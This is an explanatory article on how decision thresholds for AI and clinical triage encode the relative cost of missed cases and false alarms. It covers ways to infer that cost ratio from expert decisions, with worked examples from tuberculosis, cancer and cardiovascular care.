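# Inferring the Relative Cost of Missed Cases and False Alarms from Expert Decisions to Set AI Triage Thresholds

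## What does a decision threshold say about the cost of errors?

Triage is the sorting of cases by whether, or how soon, they need attention. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, and software now does part of it by scoring X-rays, mammograms and patient records. Staff then act on the cases that score above a cut-off. No cut-off separates the cases perfectly. A low one sends healthy people for unnecessary tests, and a high one leaves some sick people without care. Whoever chooses the cut-off therefore makes a judgment, knowingly or not, about how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a way to calculate a cut-off from the relative costs of the two mistakes, or to infer those relative costs from a cut-off.

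In tuberculosis screening, for example, health programmes with few radiologists use software that scores each chest X-ray, and people with high scores go on to a molecular test of their sputum. A false positive is a case on which the programme acts without need, here a person without tuberculosis who takes the molecular test. A false negative is a case that needed action and got none, here a person with tuberculosis whom the programme sends home. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, report that raising one product's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 in a project in the Philippines increased the estimated share of molecular tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the estimated share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. These estimates are rough because most people with low scores never took the molecular test. Whether the trade was good depends on the relative costs of a needless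 test and a missed case.

### From costs to a threshold, and back

Suppose a person has tuberculosis with probability p. Acting is a mistake only if the person is healthy, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Not acting is a mistake only if the person is ill, so its expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. When p is small, doing nothing is cheaper. When p is large, acting is cheaper. The changeover comes where the two expected costs are equal:

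(1 − p) × C_FP = p × C_FN

Write R for the cost ratio, C_FN divided by C_FP. Dividing both sides by C_FP gives 1 − p = pR, and the solution is the decision threshold t, the probability above which acting is the better choice:

t = 1 / (1 + R)

| Cost ratio R | Decision threshold t | Rule for the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Act when disease is more likely than not |
| 4 | 20% | Act at a risk of one in five |
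| 9 | 10% | Act at a risk of one in ten |
| 99 | 1% | Act at a risk of one in a hundred |

Solving for R instead gives R = (1 − t)/t, the odds against disease at the threshold. A doctor who treats only at a risk of 10% or more behaves as if one missed case were as bad as nine needless treatments. A small error in measuring a low threshold produces a large error in R. Lowering the threshold from 2% to 1% raises R from 49 to 99, while lowering it from 50% to 49% hardly changes R.

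The cost of an error is how much worse its outcome is than that of the correct decision for the same patient. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They express each outcome as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for an untreated cancer, 15 for a cancer that surgeons find and treat, 5 for an operation on a benign tumour, and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. A false negative therefore costs 95 − 15 = 80, since 15% of women with cancer die or suffer severe illness even when treated, and a false positive costs 5 − 0 = 5. The ratio is 80/5 = 16, not 95/5 = 19, and the threshold is 1/17, or about 6%.

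The ratio of sixteen needless operations for every cancer found applies to women whose risk is exactly at the 6% threshold, the lowest risk at which surgery is worthwhile. Most women above the threshold have a far higher risk, so a clinic using it performs far fewer needless operations per cancer found. In the data that Wynants and colleagues used, 64% of the women above the threshold had cancer, which is roughly one false positive for every two true positives.

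### Benefit, harm and the limits of what a threshold reveals

Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, brought this reasoning into medicine in 1975. They used utilities, which are numbers that express how good an outcome is. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out their definitions. The net benefit of treatment, B, is the utility of treating a patient who has the disease minus the utility of leaving that patient untreated. The net harm, H, is the utility of leaving a healthy patient untreated minus the utility of treating that patient. The threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), which is the formula above with B as the cost of a false negative, H as the cost of a false positive, and B/H as the cost ratio.

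The 1975 model assumes that the doctor has no further test to order. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a test, which split the single threshold into two. The doctor withholds treatment below the "testing" threshold, treats without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and tests and follows the result in between. This matters when inferring costs from behaviour, since a doctor who does not treat today may only be waiting for a test result.

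*A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, lists the model's other simplifying assumptions: the patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective and well-defined treatment exists, and the treatment harms the sick and the healthy equally. A patient with a cough and a shadow on the lung, who may have tuberculosis, pneumonia or old scars, fits these assumptions only loosely.

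Even where the model fits, an observer can infer only the ratio of the two costs from a threshold. Doubling both costs leaves the threshold unchanged, so a threshold of 10% is compatible with costs of 9 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm, or of 900 and 100, in deaths, dollars or any other unit. The threshold also stays the same if a change in the disease makes treated and untreated patients worse off by the same amount, because only the difference between them enters the formula. An observer who sees a doctor act at 1% therefore cannot tell whether the doctor thinks missed cases are very harmful or false alarms are nearly harmless. The ratio depends on circumstances as well as values. Wynants and colleagues note that false positives do more harm in a health system with long waiting lists, because they delay treatment for patients who need it. Two hospitals that care equally about missed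 cancers can therefore have good reason to use different thresholds.

### The ROC curve and prevalence

The threshold formula uses probabilities, but researchers usually describe a test by its error rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and is shown on the vertical axis. The false positive rate, on the horizontal axis, is the share of healthy people whom it flags, which equals one minus the specificity. A very strict cut-off gives a point at the bottom left, and lowering the cut-off moves the point up and to the right. The point on the curve where a person or system actually works is called the operating point. A curve that bulges further towards the top left corner reflects greater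 diagnostic skill, which is the ability to tell the sick from the healthy whatever the cut-off.

The best operating point depends on the cost ratio and also on prevalence, the proportion of people in the group who have the disease. Call the prevalence π. The expected cost per person, in units of one false positive, is

R × π × (1 − true positive rate) + (1 − π) × false positive rate

*Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Estimation of Multiple Tests* uses this expression to choose cut-offs for tuberculosis tests in cattle. Now lower the cut-off slightly, so that the true positive rate rises by a small amount a and the false positive rate by a small amount b. The change saves R × π × a and costs (1 − π) × b. It is worth making as long as a/b, which is the slope of the curve at that point, exceeds (1 − π)/(πR). At the best operating point the gain and the loss balance:

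slope = [(1 − π)/π] / R

The slope equals the odds against disease divided by the cost ratio. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* uses this rule, which it credits to Metz, to find the liver stiffness at which treatment should begin.

With a prevalence of 10% and a cost ratio of 9, the odds against disease are 9 to 1 and the best slope is 1. In a screening programme where only 1% of people have the disease, the same ratio gives a best slope of 11, which lies much nearer the strict end of the curve. The right rule in both settings is to act at a risk of 10%, but it takes stronger evidence to raise a person to that risk when the disease is rarer. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* notes that the slope of the ROC curve at a cut-off is the likelihood ratio there, or how much more common that test result is among the sick than among the healthy. Multiplying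 the odds of disease in the group by this likelihood ratio gives the odds for a person at the cut-off, which equal 1/R, as in the threshold formula.

The slope formula can also be used in reverse, to infer the cost of errors from a chosen cut-off. *Meta-analysis of diagnostic cell-free circulating microRNAs for breast cancer detection* uses the cut-offs that researchers chose for experimental blood tests, together with the curve and the prevalence, to compute how costly those researchers implicitly considered a missed cancer. The calculation assumes that they weighed missed cancers against false alarms, "consciously or intuitively", when they chose the cut-offs.

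### Calibration

A cut-off on a program's output is a decision threshold only if the output is a calibrated probability, meaning one that matches the observed frequency. Among 100 women to whom a calibrated model gives a 30% risk of cancer, about 30 have it. If the output is not calibrated, someone using the formula can choose a bad cut-off or draw the wrong conclusion about the relative cost of errors from a cut-off that someone else has set.

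*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a small numerical example of the first problem. It assumes a cost ratio of 2, which makes the correct threshold one third. An overconfident model, whose predictions are too extreme, estimates a risk of 23% for patients whose true risk is 40%. Those patients fall below the threshold and go without care, even though the threshold is correct.

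The ovarian cancer data illustrate the second. If both errors count equally, a calibrated model should make the fewest mistakes at a cut-off of 50%, but ADNEX made the fewest at 31%. The published sensitivities and specificities imply that roughly three in five of the women with predicted risks between 31% and 50% had cancer, so the model underestimated risk in that range for this group of patients. Putting 31% into the inverted formula would give a cost ratio of 2.2, even though the rule behind the cut-off treated the two errors as equal.

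Many scores are further from probabilities than that. Chen and colleagues describe a South African comparison of 12 commercial tuberculosis products in which a threshold of 0.5 caught fewer than half of the cases with one product and 89.1% with another. A score of 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning, and no cost ratio follows from it until someone has checked how often people with that score are ill. The check need not show that all of a model's probabilities are correct. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) show that a model can support the best decisions at a given threshold if it is calibrated there, provided that people above the threshold really have a higher risk than the threshold and people below it a lower one.

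### Diagnosis and prognosis

In the tuberculosis and cancer examples, the patient either has the disease or doesn't on the day of the decision. Many other medical decisions concern an event that may happen later, such as a stroke, and a treatment that prevents only some strokes. Everyone who takes the treatment bears its burden, including people it fails to protect.

Let p be the risk of the event without treatment, h the harm of the event, b the burden of the treatment, and e its efficacy, the share of events that it prevents. Treating costs b + p(1 − e)h on average, and not treating costs ph. The two are equal when

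p = b / (e × h)

so the threshold is the burden of treatment divided by efficacy times the harm of the event. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues reach the same result by a route that clinicians may find easier: decide how many patients it would be worth treating to prevent one event, multiply that number by the efficacy, and take the reciprocal.

Djulbegovic and colleagues apply the formula to rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots and can cause bleeding. In the trial they use, 7.1% of patients on placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug had another clot, an efficacy of 81.2%. They put the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8%. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot exceeds 4.8/0.812, or 5.9%. If a bleed is three quarters as bad, as most patients see it according to research they cite, the threshold drops to 4.4%. If they had used the diagnostic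 formula, counting the clot as both the disease and the harm it does, the threshold would have been 83%, which no guideline recommends. They attribute part of the gap between calculated thresholds and medical practice to confusing the two formulas.

The difference matters just as much when the formula is used to infer a cost ratio from a threshold. *Developing clinical prediction models* reports that the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends cholesterol-lowering treatment when the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke reaches 10%, which implies a cost ratio of 9. This ratio compares the net benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke with the burden of treating someone who would not. It does not mean that the institute regards a heart attack as nine times as bad as ten years of tablets. If, for illustration, the tablets prevented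 a quarter of these events, a 10% threshold would imply that an event is 40 times as bad as the burden of treatment. A person who would otherwise have an event would then gain a quarter of 40, which is 10, and lose 1 to the burden of treatment, for a net gain of 9. A person who would not have one would lose 1. Inferring how bad someone considers a heart attack therefore requires knowing how effective they believe the treatment to be, as well as the ratio.

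### Cost ratios that nobody wrote down

An AI triage system applies one threshold to every patient, so its buyer or builder must choose a number in advance, which a doctor deciding case by case never has to do. The formula would give that number if the costs were known, but they rarely are. Wynants and colleagues observe that reliable data on costs and benefits are scarce and may not carry over from one place or period to another. Developers tend to fall back on rules that need only a data set, but each of these rules still implies a cost ratio.

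The simplest way to set a threshold is to pick the cut-off that makes the fewest errors, or to leave it at 0.5. Both treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. So does accuracy, the share of correct answers, which is the standard measure of success in machine learning. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. At the third, a health conference, the area under the ROC curve, which averages over cut-offs without choosing one, was more common than accuracy.

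Medical researchers often choose the cut-off that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Its inventor wrote in 1950 that the index treats the two errors as equally undesirable, but Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that this is true only when half of the people tested have the disease. The index is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, and putting that slope into the slope formula gives R = (1 − π)/π. Choosing the cut-off this way therefore treats one missed case as equivalent to three false alarms at a prevalence of 25%, and one false alarm as equivalent to three missed cases at 75%. The ratio depends on prevalence and not on anyone's view of the harms. With this ratio, the threshold formula gives a threshold equal to the prevalence, so using the Youden index amounts to acting on everybody whose risk is above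 average. In Smits's example, an oncologist who used the index when testing for lung cancer would have to value a missed cancer differently in men and in women because the disease is more common in men. Smits does not reject the index outright. In a rare disease it produces a sensitive test, which suits a screening programme where a positive result leads only to a visit to a doctor.

A study of AI in breast screening shows how large the hidden ratio can become. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that removes low-risk mammograms from radiologists' workload. They offered two cut-offs as illustrations, without recommending either, and called the one from the Youden index "mathematically optimal". Their data held 864 cancers among 114,229 mammograms, a prevalence of 0.76%, so this cut-off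 is optimal for someone who considers a missed cancer 131 times as bad as having a radiologist read a normal scan. The paper does not mention this figure. Some people would find it reasonable, and others would find it far too low because a false alarm here takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time.

Fixing the sensitivity in advance is a third way of avoiding the question of how much each error costs. *Beyond Blur* (2026) describes a program that checks whether photographs of skin are good enough for a dermatologist to assess. It rejects the Youden index because the two errors differ in cost, and instead takes the highest cut-off that still passes at least 90% of the usable photographs. On the program's calibrated probabilities, that cut-off was 0.488. This implies a cost ratio of 1.05, so the rule treats the two errors as almost equally costly even though it was chosen because their costs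 differ.

Some developers state a ratio, but they seldom argue for the number. *A machine-learning model for reducing misdiagnosis in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia*, which concerns a dangerous reaction to a blood thinner, penalises false negatives four times as heavily as false positives on the grounds that missed cases are more serious than overtreatment. That is a reason for a ratio above 1, but it would support 2 or 20 equally well. *CRS-Triage* (2026), an emergency triage system, penalises under-triage three times as heavily as over-triage because its developers tried several ratios and found that 3 gave a practical compromise. With equal penalties, the rate of under-triage rose by 3.4 percentage points from 9.6%. The experiment shows that the ratio matters, but it cannot identify the right one, because judging the compromise already requires a view of how bad each error is. Hospitals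 that buy a finished product may not be able to set the threshold themselves. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial tools at their manufacturers' default settings because adjustable thresholds were not available for both.

### Reading the ratio from what experts do

Doctors made these trade-offs long before triage software existed. If a doctor treats patients whose risk is 20% but not those whose risk is 10%, the doctor's threshold lies between 10% and 20%, and the cost ratio between 4 and 9. With enough such decisions, an analyst could narrow the range to a single recovered threshold without asking the doctor to state the cost of a missed case.

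de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, call this the descriptive approach and contrast it with the prescriptive one, which calculates the threshold from data on death and illness. For tuberculosis that the usual microscope test misses, the calculations put the threshold at around 2% to 3%, a cost ratio of roughly 30 to 50. Most physicians, when asked, say that they would not treat below 20% to 50%, a ratio between 1 and 4. A programme that set its software by the first figure would treat many people whom its own doctors would send home.

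A few researchers have already applied thresholds drawn from clinicians' behaviour to AI models. *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* tested an emergency department model at several cut-offs, including 42.3%, the probability at which half of the primary care clinicians in an earlier study would treat. That threshold implies a cost ratio of about 1.4, so these clinicians acted as if a missed infection were only slightly worse than a needless course of antibiotics. They may believe that, but they may also have misjudged the risk, had trouble telling infected patients from the rest, or worked under pressures that an emergency department does not share. Any of these could produce the same 42.3%.

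## When do observed decisions determine a cost ratio?

Inverse decision theory infers a decision-maker's cost ratio from observed yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. An analyst can determine the ratio exactly if the decision-maker decides well enough, but cannot determine it without assuming something about how that person thinks. Medical data fall between these two cases.

### Working backwards from a standard of care

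Researchers in Houston, among them Kalatu Davies and Richard Swartz, developed the method in the early 2000s for cervical cancer screening. Under the standard of care, a positive Pap smear led to a colposcopy (an examination of the cervix under magnification), a positive colposcopy led to a biopsy, and a positive biopsy led to treatment. The researchers could estimate how often each test was wrong, but they had no agreed figure for how bad a needless treatment was compared with an untreated lesion. *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2004) therefore assumed that the standard of care was the best strategy available and looked for the costs that would make it so.

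Each alternative to the standard of care gives one inequality. For example, a clinic could skip the biopsy and treat every woman with a positive colposcopy. Using published error rates and data on 624 women, the researchers calculated that this strategy would be better if the net harm of treating a healthy woman were less than 1.4 times the extra cost of a biopsy. If the standard of care is best, the harm must therefore be at least 1.4 times that cost. Combining all the inequalities, they found that the net harm of treating a healthy woman is at least 0.0862 times the net benefit of treating a diseased one. The cost ratio R is the inverse of that figure, so it is at most 11.6, and the decision threshold is at least 7.9%.

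They obtained a bound instead of a single value because yes-or-no tests sort women into only a few levels of risk. Suppose women who test positive have a 40% risk of disease and women who test negative have a 5% risk. A clinic that treats only women who test positive could have any threshold between 5% and 40%, and so any cost ratio between 1.5 and 19.

The bound also depends on the assumption that the standard of care is optimal, and the Houston group did not settle whether it is. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006), in *Inverse decision theory*, found evidence in favour of the standard of care. A year later Davies, Cox and colleagues (2007), in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, concluded that it was probably not optimal, and that a biopsy for every woman with a positive smear would be better. They argued that the method is useful even then, since an analyst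 can work out which costs would justify a doubtful rule and ask whether those costs are reasonable. But judging that requires some independent knowledge of the costs, and the researchers had turned to the method because such knowledge was hard to get.

### From four costs to one number

Two computer scientists at Berkeley later worked out when the inference succeeds and how much data it needs. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use the example of an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The decision has four possible outcomes, each with its own loss: a true positive (L_TP), a false negative (L_FN), a false positive (L_FP) and a true negative (L_TN). The expected loss of any rule the doctor might follow is

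L_TN × P(healthy) + L_TP × P(ill) + (L_FP − L_TN) × P(false positive) + (L_FN − L_TP) × P(false negative)

The first two terms are the same whatever the doctor does, so only the two differences in brackets can affect the choice of rule. Dividing both differences by their sum changes the units but not the best rule, and leaves a single unknown:

c = (L_FP − L_TN) / [(L_FP − L_TN) + (L_FN − L_TP)]

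In these units a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c, so c is the decision threshold, 1/(1 + R). Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is always better than the corresponding mistake, so c lies between 0 and 1.

Let q be the probability that a patient needs treatment, given everything the doctor knows. The best rule is to treat when q is at least c. So c must lie between the highest q among untreated patients and the lowest q among treated patients. Any value in that gap fits the data equally well.

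### How many decisions are enough?

The gap closes only if the doctor sees patients near the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate is within ε of the true c, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of decisions m satisfies

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

Here p_c measures how densely cases lie around the threshold. At least a fraction p_c × ε of all cases must have risks within ε above the threshold, and at least the same fraction must have risks within ε below it.

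The estimate is accurate enough once the sample contains at least one case from the narrow band above the threshold and one from the band below. The probability that none of the m cases falls in a given band is at most (1 − p_c × ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−m × p_c × ε). At the stated sample size, this exponential bound equals δ/2, so the probability that either band is empty is at most δ.

Suppose a doctor's true threshold is 10%, and an analyst wants an estimate between 8% and 12% with 95% confidence. Then ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05. If 4% of patients have risks between 8% and 10%, and another 4% between 10% and 12%, then p_c is 2 and the formula gives 3.69/0.04, or 93 decisions. If only 0.4% of patients fall into each band, the analyst needs 923 decisions.

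Estimating the threshold at between 8% and 12% still leaves the cost ratio anywhere from 7.3 to 11.5. Lower thresholds, which screening programmes often use, must be estimated much more precisely. To place a cost ratio of 99 between 90 and 110, the analyst must locate a threshold of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, which takes 1,845 decisions with the same density of cases.

Laidlaw and Russell also show that, for any method, there are problems that require at least ln(1/(2δ))/(8 × p_c × ε) decisions. In the first example this minimum is about 7, well below 93. But both numbers grow in the same way as cases near the threshold become rarer or the analyst asks for more precision, so a better method could not avoid that growth.

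If every case is clear-cut, p_c is zero and no sample is large enough to determine c. In one of their examples, about quarantine during an outbreak of a dangerous disease, nobody would detain a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, however they weigh public health against freedom of movement. People would disagree about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result, and each person's decision would show something about how they make the trade-off. Similarly, a doctor who treats a thousand obvious heart attacks and sends home a thousand healthy visitors has done what any competent doctor would, so we can infer only that c lies between 0 and 1.

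Uncertainty therefore helps the analyst infer the cost ratio, although it makes the doctor's decision harder. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge this tension, since other researchers who infer preferences deliberately ask questions that people find easy to answer. Only borderline cases can determine the threshold, and doctors are most likely to waver on those cases.

### Doctors who do not use the best rule

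So far we have assumed that the doctor makes perfect use of all the available information. Laidlaw and Russell relax this assumption by supposing that the doctor picks the best rule from a restricted set. For example, a hurried emergency doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignore the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

If the analyst knows which data the doctor uses, the analyst can replace the full risk with the risk given those data alone. Suppose a patient's complete record implies a 40% risk of a heart attack, while blood pressure and heart rate alone imply 10%. The doctor, who uses only those two measurements, sends the patient home. An analyst working from the complete record would conclude that the threshold is above 40% and the cost ratio below 1.5, while one who knows what the doctor looked at would conclude only that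 the threshold is above 10% and the ratio below 9. The sample-size formula stays the same, provided that raising c never makes the best rule in the set switch a patient from no treatment to treatment.

This case also shows why someone might want the cost ratio instead of a program that copies the doctor. Such a program would ignore the ECG too, but a builder who knew the ratio could apply the doctor's priorities to the whole record.

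Often the analyst does not know which data the doctor uses, and must infer both the cost ratio and the doctor's way of judging patients from the decisions. This requires more decisions. When the tolerated error is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed instead of doubling it. If the doctor relies on a few items from a long record, the number of decisions needed grows with the number of items used, but only with the logarithm of the number of items available.

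Laidlaw and Russell add a further condition, which they call smoothness. Roughly, if a rival explanation matches the doctor's rule perfectly, a small change in the cost ratio must not produce a clear mismatch. In their example of a case that fails this condition, two measurements are always either both high or both low. One doctor treats when the first is high and another treats when the second is high, so they treat exactly the same patients, and an analyst could not tell from any number of records which doctor made the decisions. But a patient at the first doctor's cut-off has a 40% risk judged by the first measurement alone, and a patient at the second doctor's cut-off has a 60% risk judged by the second alone. The first doctor therefore has a cost ratio of 1.5 and considers a missed case worse than a false alarm, while the second has a ratio of 0.67 and holds the opposite view.

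Laidlaw and Russell prove that assuming doctors come close to the best rule, without specifying how they fall short, is not enough to determine the cost ratio, even with unlimited data. Near the threshold, the two options have almost the same expected cost, so a doctor can use the wrong threshold and still be nearly optimal. For example, with a cost ratio of 9, a patient at 12% risk should receive treatment, but withholding it raises the expected cost by only 0.2 of a false positive (0.12 × 9 = 1.08 for withholding, against 0.88 for treating).

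All of these results also assume that doctors minimise expected loss, but some evidence suggests they do so only approximately. *How do physicians decide to treat* describes an experiment in which 41 physicians judged written cases. More of them treated when the benefit was larger relative to the harm, as a threshold model predicts, but a model based on anticipated regret fitted their choices slightly better than expected utility did. If regret drives the decision, the recovered ratio compares how much the doctor would regret each mistake, which may not match the harm to the patient.

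### Fitting a curve to inconsistent decisions

Real doctors do not switch cleanly at one level of risk. The same doctor may treat one patient at 9% and leave another untreated at 13%, and then no threshold fits every decision. The usual practical solution is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of treatment at each risk r:

P(treat) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × r))

The curve crosses one half at r = −a/b. Analysts often take this 50% point, the risk at which the doctor treats half of the cases, as the recovered threshold. With a = −2 and b = 20, for example, the 50% point is 10%, and the doctor treats 88% of patients whose risk is 20%. With a = −10 and b = 100, the 50% point is still 10%, but the doctor treats 88% of patients whose risk is 12%.

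The slope b has a meaning of its own if the inconsistency comes from noisy choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a model in which people choose at random between equally good options, and choose the better one almost every time when the difference is large compared with their noise, σ. For a patient at risk r, the expected cost of not treating minus that of treating is

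r × C_FN − (1 − r) × C_FP = (C_FN + C_FP) × (r − t)

where t is the threshold. In the logistic version of the model, the slope is therefore b = (C_FN + C_FP)/σ. A steep curve can come from high stakes or from a steady hand, and the data cannot separate the two. The 50% point depends only on the ratio of the costs, because the noise pushes equally in both directions. If a doctor tends to treat whenever in doubt, that symmetry fails and the 50% point lies below the threshold that the costs would justify.

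Pooling several doctors flattens the curve in a different way. Suppose half of the doctors in a hospital always treat at any risk above 5%, and the other half only above 25%. Between 5% and 25%, exactly half of the patients receive treatment. A logistic curve fitted to these decisions would place the 50% point at perhaps 15%, which implies a cost ratio of about 6, though the doctors' actual ratios are 19 and 3.

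In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, Boland and Lehmann (2010) avoid this problem by fitting a separate curve for each doctor. Their 58 participants, nearly all glaucoma specialists, judged 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers then merged the answers into "no", "unsure" and "yes". They define the threshold as the risk at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. In their model, this is halfway between the risk at which half of the answers are "unsure" or "yes" and the risk at which half are "yes".

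Three specialists never recommended treatment, which shows only that their thresholds are higher than the greatest risk among the 50 patients. Boland and Lehmann set these thresholds at the midpoint between that risk and 100%, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. To estimate a doctor's threshold, a study needs cases on both sides of it. If some doctors are unusually cautious or bold, a few extra cases at the extremes can be more useful than many in the middle.

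Boland and Lehmann took each patient's risk from a published calculator instead of asking participants to estimate it, because earlier research had found doctors to be poor at putting numbers on risk. This puts all the thresholds on one scale, but the scale reflects the calculator's estimates rather than the doctors' own. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) apply a logistic model to AI systems. They ask each system for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a decision, then infer the ratio using the system's own probabilities instead of an outside estimate. They also check how often a single ratio reproduces the decisions, and any study of doctors could do the same.

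### Can behaviour separate preferences from irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise the more basic objection that behaviour alone cannot rule out any preferences. They model a decision-maker as a reward function, which expresses what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

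A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 10% may have a cost ratio of 9 and reason perfectly. The same decisions could also come from a doctor who has no preferences and treats above 10% out of habit, or from one who wants patients to come to harm but is so bad at achieving it that the opposite happens every time. Watching the doctor in more situations does not help, because any preferences can still be paired with some planner, however strange, that turns them into the observed decisions.

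Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. The explanation from habit needs little more than a description of the behaviour, so it is among the shortest. Reversing both the doctor's wants and the doctor's competence adds almost nothing to the length, so an incompetent doctor who means harm is about as simple an explanation as a competent one who means well. A realistic account is longer because it has to specify which biases people have and how strong each one is. The claim that the realistic account is longer is a conjecture, supported by psychological evidence and by the failure of past attempts to find a simple theory of human irrationality, but the other steps are enough to show that simplicity cannot pick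 out the right explanation.

They conclude that observation cannot supply the "normative assumptions" an observer needs, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on them.

Laidlaw and Russell accept that the preferences of a suboptimal decision-maker cannot in general be learned, so their model makes several normative assumptions. One is that a correct decision is better than a mistake, which rules out a malicious doctor. Another is that the doctor chooses the best rule in some set, which rules out decisions made purely from habit. Few people would object to either assumption about a practising physician. Under these assumptions, the cost ratio is the only unknown.

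Laidlaw and Russell's most important assumption is less secure. They assume that the doctor and the analyst both know the true relation between a patient's information and the patient's risk. But a doctor with cost ratio R might consistently overestimate the odds of disease by a factor of k. This doctor acts when the believed odds reach 1/R, which happens when the true odds are 1/(kR), so an analyst who uses the true risks infers a cost ratio of kR. For example, a doctor with a ratio of 3 who triples the odds believes that a 10% risk is 25%, and therefore makes the same decisions as an accurate doctor with a ratio of 9.

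Their restricted sets of rules do not cover this mistake. The rules allow a doctor to give too much weight to chest pain and too little to age, but only if the doctor then places the cut-off where it works best on actual patients. A doctor might find that cut-off by experience if feedback is reliable, but has little chance of correcting a wrong one without learning what happened to the patients sent home. So the model excludes the bizarre explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, but not the ordinary and quite likely explanation that the doctor misjudges risk.

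*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. It proves that a person who misperceives successes and failures at fixed rates makes the same choices as an unbiased person in a world with different payoffs. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two they are watching, however long the record. Giving people a run of bad results can expose confirmation bias, because a biased person sticks with the failing option, but the same test can fail to detect a fixed misperception. Medical analysts are in a somewhat better position because they often know how patients fared and can establish what the world was like, but they still do not know what the doctor believed about it.

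Results for other kinds of decision-maker are also partial. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, consider people who are unsure what each option will bring them and pay limited attention to finding out. An analyst who does not know their initial beliefs can identify only some components of their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) concerns someone who is still learning and whose average performance approaches the best possible. In general, an analyst can recover only that person's preferred action in each situation. This is still enough to locate a triage threshold, which requires knowing only whether a doctor prefers to treat at each level of risk.

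### Conditions for inferring a ratio from medical decisions

An analyst can infer a doctor's cost ratio from a recovered threshold only if they know the risk of each case at the time the doctor decided. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the true distribution is known, and concede that it rarely is in practice. The calculator that Boland and Lehmann used had a concordance index between 0.68 and 0.73. This means that, when comparing a patient who developed glaucoma with one who didn't, it gave the higher risk to the one who did in about seven of ten pairs. Real treatment records are harder still to use because doctors see things that no risk score contains.

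The doctor must also hold correct beliefs about those risks, or the analyst must measure the beliefs separately. The obvious way to measure them is to ask the doctor for a probability with each decision, but this assumes that the doctor based the decision on that probability.

Third, all of the decisions must reflect the same cost ratio. A doctor may weigh errors differently for children and adults, or at the end of a night shift, and a single curve would then give an average that may not match any ratio the doctor used. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for each group of patients. In their example, a difference in c between insured and uninsured patients could indicate unfair treatment. Each group must then contain enough borderline cases to meet the sample-size formula by itself.

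Finally, the doctor must be free to act on the threshold. Suppose a ward has five free beds and the doctor always admits the five patients at greatest risk. The last patient admitted might have a risk of 5% on a quiet day and 30% on a busy day. An analyst who overlooked the bed limit would infer a cost ratio of 19 on the first day and 2.3 on the second, even though the doctor's values had not changed. Strict protocols cause a similar problem, since the decisions then reflect the judgment of whoever wrote the protocol.

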